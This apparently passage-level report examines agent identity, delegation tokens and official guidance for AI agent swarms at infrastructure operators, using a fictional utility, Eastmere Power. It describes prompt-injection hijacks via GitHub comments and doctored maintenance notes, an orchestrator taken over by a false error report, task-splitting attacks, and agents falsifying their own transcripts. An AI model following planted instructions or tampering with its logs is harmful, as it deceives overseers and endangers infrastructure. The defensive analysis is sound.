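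The scan also reveals little about who owns the servers. More than a fifth of the services were in Amazon's data centres, where the internet address identifies Amazon, not its customer. Censys sorted the services by the names of their tools and found 41 related to health care, 74 that monitor or control connected devices and smart homes, and nine that process payments. Another 322 were classed as civic or government services, but almost all of these probably came from a single family of near-identical local sites, which accounted for 319 services in the scan. Censys had no category for power, water or telecoms. A health-care tool may belong to a hospital or be a student's project, so the number of infrastructure operators among the owners of the 12,520 services is unknown.

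The share of MCP servers that are open is even harder to establish than the number of open servers. *Exposing the Unseen*, by Goldberg, reports that an earlier scan by the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers. Knostic checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without a login. But a scan may not recognize a server as an MCP server if it requires a login, and would then leave it out of the count. The result is therefore consistent with most servers requiring a login, as well as with none requiring one.

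A firewall hides servers in a different way, by dropping the scanner's message before it arrives. Knostic acknowledges that many servers may be running on private networks. Those servers are probably the ones that matter most to an infrastructure operator. If Eastmere's switching tools sat on its internal network without a login, no outside scan would list them, but any intruder who reached that network could call them. The attacker who stopped the Polish turbine got in through a private network with the same weakness.

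Requiring a login would keep strangers out of an open server, but it wouldn't prevent them from hijacking an agent that has legitimate access. Censys illustrates this with a May 2025 demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in a public GitHub comment and got such an agent to reveal private projects.

### Counting OpenClaw

Counts of exposed installations of OpenClaw, the personal agent program on which researchers tested a self-spreading attack, vary even more. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives 21,639 on 31 January 2026. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 at 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The self-published site longform.social cites a SecurityScorecard count of 135,000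 in February and a Censys count of 63,070 at the end of March.

Some of the variation is real, because the program was spreading quickly, and the rest comes from the method. In January, Censys searched for web pages with the title of OpenClaw's control panel under two of its earlier names. A matching title shows that a stranger can reach the panel, but not that they can get past it, so the counts include visible installations whether or not they have a password.

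By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. An installation is therefore visible from the internet only if somebody chose to change the setup or made a mistake while changing it. The counts are good evidence that thousands of people expose a powerful agent this way, but they provide no information about control rooms.

### Break-in tests at infrastructure operators

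CISA has better evidence on operators, though the evidence predates most agents. Its staff try to break into organisations' networks with permission and record what works. The latest results CISA lists cover 143 assessments across several infrastructure sectors in the fiscal year ending September 2023 (CISA, 2024). The most common way to gain access was a valid account, meaning somebody else's working login. The HIPAA Journal's *Valid Credentials Most Common Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks on Critical Infrastructure* reports that this method accounted for 41% of successful attacks.

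The sample includes federal agencies, state and local bodies, and infrastructure operators, but the published summaries don't give the number of each. It is also unclear what the percentage is a share of. CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) defines its percentages as each technique's success rate across 145 assessments, which differs from a share of successful attacks. CISA warns in *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* that the sample is too small to represent the country's infrastructure.

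The figure for fiscal year 2022 was 54%, from 121 assessments. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the accounts included default administrator logins and former employees' accounts that nobody had removed. The fall from 54% to 41% may only mean that CISA tested different organisations.

These tests show what happens to accounts that nobody looks after. They provide no direct evidence about agents, but agents are adding more such accounts. Only 21% of organisations in the Token survey had a formal process for retiring an agent. An agent left running after its project ends is much like a former employee whose login still works, except that no personnel department keeps track of when the agent's work has ended.

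### What a useful survey would ask

CISA could also fill the gap. By August 2024 its free scanning service covered 7,791 infrastructure organisations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Because CISA knows which organisations it is scanning, it can sort its findings by sector, which Censys can't. For example, ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that government bodies accounted for 63% of the industrial control protocols that CISA found exposed to the internet, and that energy, health care and finance were also among the top five sectors.

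A random sample of about 400 of those organisations would give results accurate to within five points, if nearly all of them replied. Comparing sectors would take about 400 from each. Organisations that sign up for scanning may be more careful than average, so the results would probably flatter the rest. The questions should ask for counts and tests instead of confidence:

- How many agents hold a credential, and how many of those share it with another agent or a person?
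- How many agents can change live equipment, and how many of those can do so without a person's approval?
- Pick 20 agent actions from last month at random. For how many can staff name the agent and the person behind it within an hour, using only the logs?
- When staff last revoked an agent's access, how long did it take, and what else stopped working?
- How many agent tool servers answer without a login when someone scans from inside the network?
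- For the last unexplained fault involving an agent, does a copy of what the agent had read still exist?

Most of these questions concern impersonation. Only the last would help investigators recognise hijacking or false evidence, and few operators could answer it from memory.

The question about live equipment would need a larger sample than the others. If 2% of operators had such an agent, a survey of 400 would find about eight, too few to draw conclusions about how operators manage its credentials. It would be more practical to use the survey to find those operators and then visit them.

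## Identity safeguards and what tests of them show

Many of the surveyed organisations let agents share logins or leave credentials in place for months. The alternative is to manage each agent's identity from when it joins a swarm until it leaves. Most of the technology for this already exists, and researchers have attacked several prototypes that combine it. These safeguards mainly address impersonation. They can also limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they do almost nothing about false evidence.

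### Enrolment and a first connection

To set up Eastmere Power's switching agent, an engineer first enters it in the company's registry with its name, its job, the person responsible for it, and a date by which somebody must decide whether Eastmere still needs it. The agent's computer then generates a pair of keys. The agent signs messages with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key, which goes into the registry.

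If someone copies the agent along with its private key, nobody can tell the copy from the original. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) concludes that operators can't ensure only one copy of an agent is running unless they tie its identity to hardware. Eastmere could do this by generating the key inside a security chip that signs on request but never releases the key. An intruder on the agent's computer could still request signatures but couldn't copy the key. The chip also keeps the key away from the language model, so a malicious note can't get the model to reveal it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes research systems that apply the same idea to other credentials. An intermediary holds the credential and carries out operations at the agent's request.

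For daily work, the agent uses a certificate that lasts perhaps an hour. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for issuing such certificates to programs, a practice engineers call workload identity. When the switching agent starts, an issuing service checks facts about the running program, such as which machine it is on, and then gives it a certificate. The program renews the certificate automatically, so there is no permanent password in a settings file to steal. SPIFFE was the only technical standard that Otsuka and colleagues rated ready for production in their review. They also note that the certificate proves that a trusted program is making the request, but doesn't show what the program will do next. A hijacked agent can renew its certificate as easily as one that is working properly.

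The agent presents the certificate whenever it opens a connection. TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, normally requires only the website to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, both sides present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key. An outsider without a registered certificate therefore can't connect to the switching agent.

Mutual TLS authenticates one connection. If the planning agent sends its plan to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator passes it to the switching agent over a separate connection, the switching agent knows that the orchestrator sent the plan but has to trust the orchestrator about what the planner wrote. A recording of the earlier connection would not help, because both ends hold the secret keys that protect the messages, so the orchestrator could have forged the recording. The proofs on signed messages require a signature that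 any member can check later, so to get that protection, Eastmere must also have the planner sign the plan itself.

### A token after two delegations

The switching agent's commands rely on authority that started with the operator. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) points out that authenticating the direct caller doesn't show that a request stays within the authority granted earlier in the workflow. The agent's token has to carry a record of that authority. After two delegations, Eastmere's token contains two grants.

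| | The operator's grant | The orchestrator's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Orchestrator | Switching agent |
| Permission | Operate switches 9, 14, 15 and 16 | Close switch 14 and open switch 9 |
| Expires | 7 pm | 7 pm |
| Further delegations allowed | One | None |
| Link to the previous grant | None | Fingerprint of the operator's grant |
| Signed with | The operator's key | The orchestrator's key |

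The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the contents of the operator's grant, so it would no longer match if anyone changed them.

The gateway reads the token in reverse order. It makes the switching agent prove that it holds its own private key, then checks the orchestrator's signature and the fingerprint. Next it compares the two grants and confirms that switches 14 and 9 are on the operator's list, that the orchestrator's grant expires no later than hers, and that she allowed one further delegation. Finally, it checks the operator's signature. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a similar check, which also looks for revoked permissions at every step and never relies on the result of an earlier check.

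If an attacker hijacks the orchestrator and makes it write "open switch 22" into its grant, the signature is genuine, but the gateway refuses because switch 22 isn't on the operator's list. If the switching agent adds switch 22 itself, the orchestrator's signature no longer matches the text. The switching agent also can't discard the narrower grant and use the operator's grant instead, because that one was issued to the orchestrator and the switching agent doesn't have the orchestrator's key.

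A narrow token limits the damage from hijacking only as far as someone could narrow it in advance. The operator included switches 15 and 16 in the token before anyone had drafted a plan, so the hijacked orchestrator could still misuse them. Eastmere's gateway limits this by also requiring the operator's signed approval of the exact plan.

OAuth, the standard behind the stolen Drift tokens, handles delegation differently. In an OAuth token exchange, the orchestrator sends its token to a central server and asks for a new one. The new token can name the operator and the chain of agents acting for her, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that nothing in the structure of the exchange prevents an agent from requesting and receiving more permissions than an earlier agent in the chain held. Eastmere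 would have to add a rule against this to its own server.

Long delegation chains can also make tokens very large. *CAPMAS* (2026) compared three methods over chains of up to 25 delegations, without running a language model. When each agent wrapped the previous token inside a new signed one, the token grew by about 33% per step and approached 2 MB by the end. CAPMAS's own method adds a 119-byte restriction to the token at each step, or about 3 kB over 25 steps. It also required less contact with the central server than the third method, token exchange. For a chain as short as Eastmere's, all three methods would produce small enough tokens.

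### How a shared key defeats the chain

Donno and colleagues built a small prototype of such a chain for medical reimbursements, in which a client, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent passed a claim along a fixed route. They tried 15 attacks, including altering the amount, impersonating the sender and replaying an old request, and the prototype rejected 14.

The remaining attack widened one agent's grant to include permission to approve the reimbursement. The prototype accepted the wider grant because it checked that the right participants appeared in the right order, but didn't compare one grant with the next. The researchers tested this check in isolation, and to carry out the whole attack, an attacker would also have needed the key that protects the record.

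They then gave the hospital's agent that key, a single secret that all the participants used to protect the record of authority. Each participant also had its own key for signing requests. The hospital's agent raised the limit on a claim from €120 to €9,000, recalculated the code that protects the record, and sent the record on with its own genuine signature, and the insurer's checks accepted it.

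The fault lies in using a shared secret, which lets anyone who can check a record also forge one. With a signature, the insurer needs only the public key to check the record, and that key can't produce a new signature. If the party that granted the authority had signed the record, the hospital's agent could not have changed the amount. Eastmere could make the same mistake in its tokens even if it issued a separate certificate to every agent.

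### Withdrawing a permission

Suppose Eastmere's security team suspects the orchestrator. Revoking its certificate is not enough if the switching agent still holds a valid token from the orchestrator. In *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), revoking a token automatically invalidates every token that descends from it. But when two operators share the forecasting agent, cancelling one operator's job shouldn't stop the other's. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent line of authority remains valid.

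The gateway also has to detect the revocation, and the proposal *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) sets out the options. Checking tokens offline is fast, but the gateway will accept a stolen token until it expires. Checking every request with a central service detects a revocation quickly but makes each request slower. A compromise is to issue tokens that last about five minutes and require agents to renew them.

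*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a proof that when tokens expire by time, the number of unauthorised actions grows with the agent's speed. Limiting the number of uses removes that dependence, and in the cited work it cut unauthorised actions by a factor of 120. At two commands a second, a thief could send 600 commands with a token that lasts five minutes, but only two with a token limited to two uses.

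Limiting how many times a token can be used causes a problem when a reply goes missing. If the switching agent sends "close switch 14" and gets no reply, the switch may or may not have moved. The agent's token may have no uses left for another attempt, and some commands are unsafe to repeat anyway. The agent should check the switch's position before trying again, which requires only permission to read. The service must also keep a record of which tokens agents have used. Donno and colleagues' prototype kept this record in memory and lost it on restart, so they make no claim about requests replayed after a restart.

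When Eastmere retires the agent, staff should cancel its access but keep its public key, because investigators may need it to check a signature years later. Review dates make it less likely that everyone forgets an agent. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities, which found that companies had 144 for every human identity.

### Prototypes under attack

SAGA (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most complete prototypes. It is for agents that belong to different people and need to contact one another. Each owner registers an agent with a central service, the Provider, and lists which other agents may contact it and how often.

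To contact another agent, an agent sends a request to the Provider, which checks the recipient's list and returns a one-time key. The two agents connect by mutual TLS and use the one-time key to calculate a shared secret. The recipient then issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. Unlike with the Drift tokens, a thief can't use a SAGA token without the caller's key. Later messages go directly between the agents.

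Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with eight malicious agents, which tried, for example, to connect without a certificate, reuse another agent's token, contact an agent that hadn't listed them, and register copies of themselves. SAGA rejected seven. The eighth had a valid token, so SAGA let it in and could only limit how long it stayed and how many requests it made. The same would be true of a hijacked agent, because it would also have a valid token.

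In tests with agents in Europe and Asia and the Provider in the western United States, SAGA added 0.165 seconds per task. Even the fastest task took about 28 seconds, mostly because the language models are slow. Registering an agent, a one-time step, took the Provider about 0.2 seconds.

Other prototypes have produced similar results. *AIP* (2026) uses tokens that gain a signed block at each delegation, and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts a broker between agents to narrow and check their permissions.

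| Prototype | Attacks tried | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syros and colleagues | 8 malicious agents | 7 rejected, 1 limited | 0.165 s per task |
| Donno and colleagues | 15 attacks | 14 rejected | 5.11 ms (median), excluding the network |
| *AIP* | 600 attempts | All rejected | 2.35 ms in a test with several agents |
| *Delegation Without Trust* | 4 types of attacker | All blocked | 0.0026 ms per check, on a laptop |

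The delays are measurements of different things, so they can't be used to rank the prototypes. But they show that delay is a poor reason to leave these checks out of a swarm of language-model agents.

The success rates are less informative. The malicious agents in SAGA's tests broke its rules, so rejecting them confirms that the program follows those rules. Donno and colleagues ran five attacks 100 times each and blocked every attempt, but caution that this doesn't estimate the chance of stopping an arbitrary attack. AIP's tests didn't compare it with an ordinary OAuth system, so they can't show how much better it is than what a company may already have.

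*Delegation Without Trust* measured how many actions an attacker could carry out in a simulated environment after taking over a helper agent. With tokens that work for any holder, the attacker could carry out all 8,100 actions. With the broker, the average was 1.5. The size of that drop depends on how narrow the simulated jobs were, and taking over a planner that has to read the whole network map would allow more actions. In another test, a stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the victim's SPIFFE certificate, so the broker depends on the service that issues the certificates.

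None of SAGA's eight attackers tried to use permitted messages to mislead another agent. Syros and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of messages would protect against attacks like the one in which Triedman and colleagues took over an orchestrator with a false error report. This seems optimistic, since one such message can be enough.

Harmless permissions can also become harmful when combined. Tallam cites an attack that split a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces and succeeded in 71% of tests across 14 business scenarios. At Eastmere, one agent might read the maintenance calendar and another the list of cables that supply the hospital. A third agent that combined their reports would learn when the hospital has no backup supply, even though every token was valid.

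Evidence from working organisations is scarce. Tallam cites one report on nine agents that ran for 90 days in a health-care company's live systems, with their credentials held by separate programs. Automated security tests there still found four serious problems.

Many other designs have no test results. Syros and colleagues note that several earlier schemes for agent identity and delegation had been proposed but not built. Otsuka and colleagues found that a draft internet standard for agent identity had unfinished sections on security. Such documents are useful for deciding what to build, but they can't show whether the designs would work.

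### When the registry itself is compromised

SAGA assumes that the Provider follows the rules and that nobody has stolen an owner's login. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) drops the assumption about the Provider and reports 16 attacks carried out from inside it. A compromised Provider can register an agent without checking that a real person is responsible for it, issue extra one-time keys to an agent that has used up its allowance, or confirm a revocation and quietly discard it. Discarding a revocation could be the most dangerous of these for Eastmere, because staff would believe they had stopped the agent.

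The strongest defence runs several copies of the Provider and acts only when enough of them agree. It needs four copies to withstand one compromised copy, the same 3m + 1 rule that applies to unsigned messages. This version handled only about 1% as many contact requests as ordinary SAGA. In a test with agents in Europe and Asia, it added about 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.3 for ordinary SAGA.

That overhead would be serious for a service with millions of agents, but Eastmere has only a handful, which contact one another a few times an hour, so it could probably run the strongest version. Ensuring that the four copies fail separately is harder. If one administrator's password opens all four, an attacker needs to steal only that password.

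Laws and colleagues also tested two defences that reduce capacity less. Monitoring compares the Provider's records with its database. It keeps about 95% of normal capacity and caught every attack in the test after a short delay. Auditing sends the Provider trial requests and checks the answers, and keeps about 85%. The simulated attacker tampered with 30% of requests, which auditing would be expected to catch three to four times a minute. By the same formula, an attacker who tampered with one request in a thousand would escape auditing for over an hour on average. Both methods detect an attack only after it has begun, so an attacker could open a switch before being caught.

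### Agent IDs for infrastructure

A neighbouring utility that has never seen Eastmere's registry can't check its certificates. Agent IDs would work across organisations. In a May 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt and colleagues want operators of critical infrastructure to require an ID from every outside agent that contacts them. Each ID would come with details about the agent, such as who is responsible for it, what it may do and which agent created it. A registry would confirm that the ID is genuine and still valid.

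Proponents of agent IDs argue mainly that IDs would make attacks easier to detect. A service often can't distinguish an agent's request from other automated traffic. With IDs, it could log what each agent does and learn what is normal for that agent, so that unusual requests stand out. A sudden rise in traffic without IDs could also signal the start of an automated attack. After an incident, investigators could trace which services the agent had contacted and which helpers it had used. Other organisations could then search their own logs for the same ID.

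In an invented example from the report, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer and also asks for the patient's past insurance records, which its ID doesn't authorise it to access. The insurer blocks the agent, warns other organisations in the health sector and calls the hospital. The hospital finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

The insurer caught the agent because the agent asked for something outside its declared job. The same check would not catch Eastmere's planner adding switch 22 to a plan, since writing plans is its job. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that an ID alone can't show whether an agent has been hijacked. They also expect that most agents running on attackers' own models will have no ID, and that an agent working through an ordinary web browser may look just like a person. Attackers might steal or forge IDs, or change them often enough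 to defeat comparisons between logs.

IDs would probably have helped only a little in the s1ngularity attack, because the hijacked coding agents searched for secrets on the developers' own computers, where no outside service was checking IDs. The attack has nonetheless been cited as a case in which IDs could help.

Security staff also have to act on the extra information that IDs provide. According to a study cited in the report, security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and leave 67% of them unread. IDs could help if they let staff quickly dismiss alerts about known agents, but they could also create more alerts. The report includes no trial that would settle this, and presents infrastructure as a sensible place to test whether IDs are worthwhile.

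IDs that reveal more help detection but reduce privacy. A record of which agents contacted which services could expose a company's suppliers or identify the employee who authorised a request. Keeping detailed logs for investigators may also conflict with European rules against holding more personal data than necessary. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that can prove an agent has a permission without revealing who granted it, but few organisations use them yet.

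The registry would be an attractive target, and covering more agents would make it more attractive. The attacks by Laws and colleagues suggest what an intruder could do with a national registry. Separate registries for each sector would limit the damage, but only if their operators agreed on a common format. Several incompatible formats are already emerging. Some identify only the organisation behind an agent, so they would not show which of Eastmere's agents had made a request.

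### Old control equipment

Many industrial controllers can't verify who sent a command. The original version of Modbus, a 1979 protocol that is still common, has no field for a password or signature, so a controller executes any correctly formatted command it receives. Newer protocols can authenticate commands, but both ends have to support this, and utilities often keep control equipment for decades.

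Eastmere's gateway can check tokens for an old controller and forward commands to it, without the tokens, over a dedicated cable. This protects the controller only while nothing else is connected to that cable. A contractor's laptop or a forgotten modem on the controller's side of the gateway could operate the switch without any credential.

Prototypes designed for offices may also need changes before they suit a plant. SAGA assumes that every agent has a public internet address, which a control network should avoid. The prototypes' delays would hardly matter for a planned switching operation, but some protective relays must exchange signals within a few milliseconds, so those signals should not pass through an agent's token check.

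Short-lived certificates introduce the risk that equipment will stop because an agent can't renew its certificate in time. If the switching agent's certificate lasts an hour and the agent renews it halfway through, the agent has between 30 and 60 minutes after the issuing service fails before its certificate expires. Storms tend to cut communications when the control room has the most switching to do. Eastmere could run a small issuing service at each major substation, or give agents there certificates that last a day and accept that a stolen one would be useful for longer.

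Certificates on the equipment itself usually last for years, which makes them easy to forget. If Eastmere installs 300 controllers in one summer with five-year certificates, all 300 certificates will expire in the summer five years later. A controller whose clock resets after a power cut may also reject a valid certificate. For equipment that controls a running process, a sensible response to an expired certificate is to raise an alarm and refuse changes to settings while letting the process continue.

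Staff would also have to work out why a command was rejected, since the cause could be an attack or an overdue renewal. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that alarms in control systems are already ambiguous in this way and cite a survey in which only 26% of practitioners rated their ability to detect threats to industrial systems as highly effective.

Revocation needs similar care because it can stop an agent partway through a task. The plan for Mill Lane closes switch 14 before opening switch 9, so two substations feed the same line for a few seconds. If the security team revokes the switching agent during that time, both substations keep feeding the line, and a fault could do more damage. The control system should show the team which step the agent has reached, and the operator should be able to finish or reverse the sequence by hand.

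Staff need a way to log in when the identity system fails. Eastmere could keep an emergency account for each substation, with its own password in a sealed envelope. Using the account would set off an alarm in the control room, and staff would change the password afterwards. The default passwords on the Polish controllers in effect gave permanent emergency access, and they were the same everywhere. Eastmere's emergency accounts should be for people only. Otherwise, an attacker could get an agent to use one by altering a maintenance note to declare an emergency.

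## Official guidance and legal duties for operators

Government agencies already recommend many of the safeguards that researchers have been testing. Their guidance reflects the judgement of people who deal with attacks professionally, which is useful while nobody has published tests on real control equipment. Most of it gives little evidence that the recommended measures work, and almost all of it is voluntary.

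### The joint guidance on AI agents

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, including ASD's ACSC, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which appeared on 1 May 2026. It sorts the risks into five classes and illustrates each with a scenario.

| Class of risk | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool it uses and approves payments. |
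| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up. An attacker enters through a scheduling add-on and reaches the agents that handle refunds. |
| Behaviour | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". It does both. |
| Structure | Agents keep handing one another unclear tasks until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's invented results. |
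| Accountability | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and the scattered logs don't show which one made the mistake. |

The agencies invented these examples, so they show what the agencies worry about but not how often such incidents happen. The scenarios are plausible, and some resemble real cases. The purchasing agent, for instance, is a confused deputy, and the log records the payments under the agent's own trusted name.

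The main demands on identity are specific:

- Each agent is a distinct principal with its own keys or certificate.
- A trusted registry lists every agent, and staff regularly compare it with the agents that are running.
- Services refuse any agent or key that the registry doesn't list.
- Agents can't change their own privileges, and they can't delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

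The first three demands address impersonation. The ban on self-granted privileges also limits what a hijacked agent can do. Prototype experiments support these demands, at least in the laboratory.

The evidence for some of the other advice is weaker. The guidance recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. It doesn't say that the approving agents should run on different models or use different data, although language models often make the same mistakes. If Eastmere Power classed a switching plan as moderate-stakes, three copies of one model could all accept the doctored maintenance note and approve the plan.

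The guidance also recommends mutual TLS between agents "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender can't later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS alone doesn't provide that, but signing authorised commands, which the guidance recommends separately, would. An operator who adopted only mutual TLS could find during an investigation that it can't prove who sent a command.

The guidance also tells operators to hold any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it, and to keep agents from writing to their logs. Three months later, investigators of the attack on Hugging Face found that agents had put false entries in their own transcripts.

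### Only low-risk tasks

Most broadly, the agencies recommend that organisations use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

The low-risk rule seems to conflict with the rest of the document, whose opening sentence states that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and whose later pages explain how to approve high-stakes actions. One way to reconcile them is to treat the rule as the starting point and the approvals as protection against agents drifting into riskier work. The guidance recommends expanding an agent's access in stages and reducing it again after failures, but it sets no test that an agent must pass before moving to the next stage.

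Taken literally, the rule would exclude Eastmere's switching agent. It would probably also exclude the Deutsche Telekom swarm that changes live network equipment, although the company could argue that reallocating capacity for a Christmas market is low-risk. The agencies let operators decide which actions are low-risk, but operators should consider an action's impact, its likelihood and whether staff can reverse it.

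The case for caution rests largely on the fact that nobody can yet reliably measure how secure an agent is. ASD's ACSC and its partners state that gaps in current tests make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They cite no trial showing that their controls reduce attacks. Some of the authors belong to intelligence agencies and may know of attacks that they can't publish, but readers can't check this.

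### Advice for control systems

The May guidance covers agents in office IT. For operational technology (OT), it refers readers to the AI principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) came out in April. Zero trust security assumes an intruder is already inside the network, so a system checks each request instead of trusting those from familiar locations. The April guide covers OT in general, and its advice on accounts mostly concerns people, suppliers and equipment.

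| | AI in OT (December 2025) | Zero trust in OT (April 2026) | AI agents (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Logs distinguish the AI from people and ordinary machines | Office and plant identity systems stay separate; old equipment may still need shared accounts | Every agent has its own registered identity |
| People | A person is involved when AI actively controls equipment | Staff always have emergency access | A person approves high-impact actions |
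| Failure | The process returns to conventional automation or manual control | Each part of the network can keep running alone | The agent stops and refers uncertain cases to a person |

The December principles give the bluntest warning about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. CISA and its partners explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and that it can invent plausible but false information. Both concerns apply even without an attacker. The agencies also warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved.

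The same document has the most useful advice on false evidence, which is to train staff to check an AI's output against other sources, such as a separate voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses. Xia's grid simulations support this, since readings from independent smart meters exposed falsified solar data that the usual checks had passed and identity controls would have missed.

The December principles otherwise offer little evidence. The worked example, about predicting generator failures, is fictional, and its 25% reduction in downtime is a target rather than a result. BP and several security vendors contributed to the text. Their experience is relevant, but some of them benefit when operators buy more monitoring.

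The April guide draws on real attacks. It names five malware families built or adapted for industrial systems, as well as Volt Typhoon, a group that has stolen administrators' credentials from office networks. These cases show that attackers do move from office networks towards plants, but not how much the recommended measures would have helped.

### Security checks and continuous operation

In their April guide, CISA and its partners accept that ordinary security rules can be dangerous in a plant. They call a blanket application of office-style zero trust "neither reasonable nor feasible". Most operational technology (OT) networks run without authentication or encryption, and a routine scan can knock an old device offline.

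The guide describes emergency access as "non-negotiable" and recommends documented procedures and, where necessary, emergency accounts that expire quickly and leave a thorough record. The May guidance, however, calls for a central service to verify identity and permission for each request. If that service failed during a storm, Eastmere's agents would stop. This is acceptable only if the operator can still open and close switches without the service.

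The guide also advises against connecting the identity systems of the office and the plant, because an attacker who controls one could then enter the other. Eastmere's swarm spans both, with a planning agent that reads maintenance notes on the office network and a switching agent that sends commands to the control system. If the swarm used a single registry, an intruder who took it over from the office could enrol a false switching agent. A single registry would be simpler, however, and the May guidance could be read as asking for one.

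Eastmere could keep two registries and have its gateway check the planner's office credentials before issuing a separate token on the plant side. The delegation chain would then span both registries, so investigators would need both sets of logs, and staff would have to cancel some permissions in two places. That extra work seems reasonable for a swarm of three agents.

The December principles prefer systems that push data out of the plant to the AI and give the AI no lasting connection back in. This suits a forecasting agent but creates a related, harder-to-avoid conflict for a switching agent, which needs some way in unless the operator enters its commands by hand or the agent runs entirely inside the control network.

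The April guide ranks signing messages as generally more important than encrypting them, because an expired certificate won't halt operations if equipment can still read the messages. Without encryption, an eavesdropper could read Eastmere's meter data, but couldn't alter it undetected while the signatures were valid and the equipment checked them.

Falling back to manual control also depends on staff who still know how to do it. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills. If Eastmere's agents have planned every switching operation for three years, the operator who takes over in a storm may never have planned one alone. Regular practice without the agents would be an inexpensive way to guard against this.

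Supplier contracts matter too, because operators can acquire AI without planning to. Some OT devices now have AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. The December principles tell operators to ask for details of such features and for the power to disable them.

### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more detailed guidance. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and took comments until 2 April. NIST (2026) asked how to prevent and limit prompt injection, in addition to questions about identity and audit, so the project covers hijacking as well as impersonation.

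Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that about 650 responses arrived by email, most with dozens of pages attached. In the same article, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts such a project.

NIST followed up with a blog post in August, which the Japanese technology site @IT summarises in *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. In the post, NIST warns against giving agents a person's login or a long-lived key, and questions how much human approval can achieve. When requests arrive constantly, people start approving them by reflex, as they do with repeated login prompts on a phone. If Eastmere's swarm asked for approval every two minutes, the operator would face 240 requests in an eight-hour shift.

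As an alternative, NIST describes approving a "flight plan" in advance and stopping the agent if it departs from it. Eastmere's signed switching plan works this way. This approach requires fewer decisions, but each one matters more, and a doctored note can still corrupt the plan before the operator signs it.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that under these principles every agent is an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

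NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described a "potential" project, which was collecting comments and did not yet have a draft project description. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) NIST plans to run demonstrations with commercial products and then publish a practice guide. Until that guide appears, operators can follow the principles but have no tested NIST design to copy.

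In September, NIST and CISA finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and forgery, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). The guidelines cover automated services as well as people but are not specific to AI agents. They cite an attack in which foreign intruders used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The agency's users had separate identities, but this did not stop intruders who could forge tokens. Eastmere would be just as exposed if someone stole the key that signs its agents' certificates.

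### What the law requires

None of the three main sets of binding rules for infrastructure discussed here expressly requires a separate identity for each AI agent.

In the US, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, which become mandatory once federal regulators approve them. Its critical infrastructure protection standards mainly cover the high-voltage network and larger power plants, so a small city's distributor like Eastmere could fall largely outside them. The standards require operators to authenticate people who log in, keep a list of default and generic accounts, know who is allowed to use each shared account, and change default passwords where the equipment allows it. Following a rule like the last one would have removed the easiest way into the Polish controllers.

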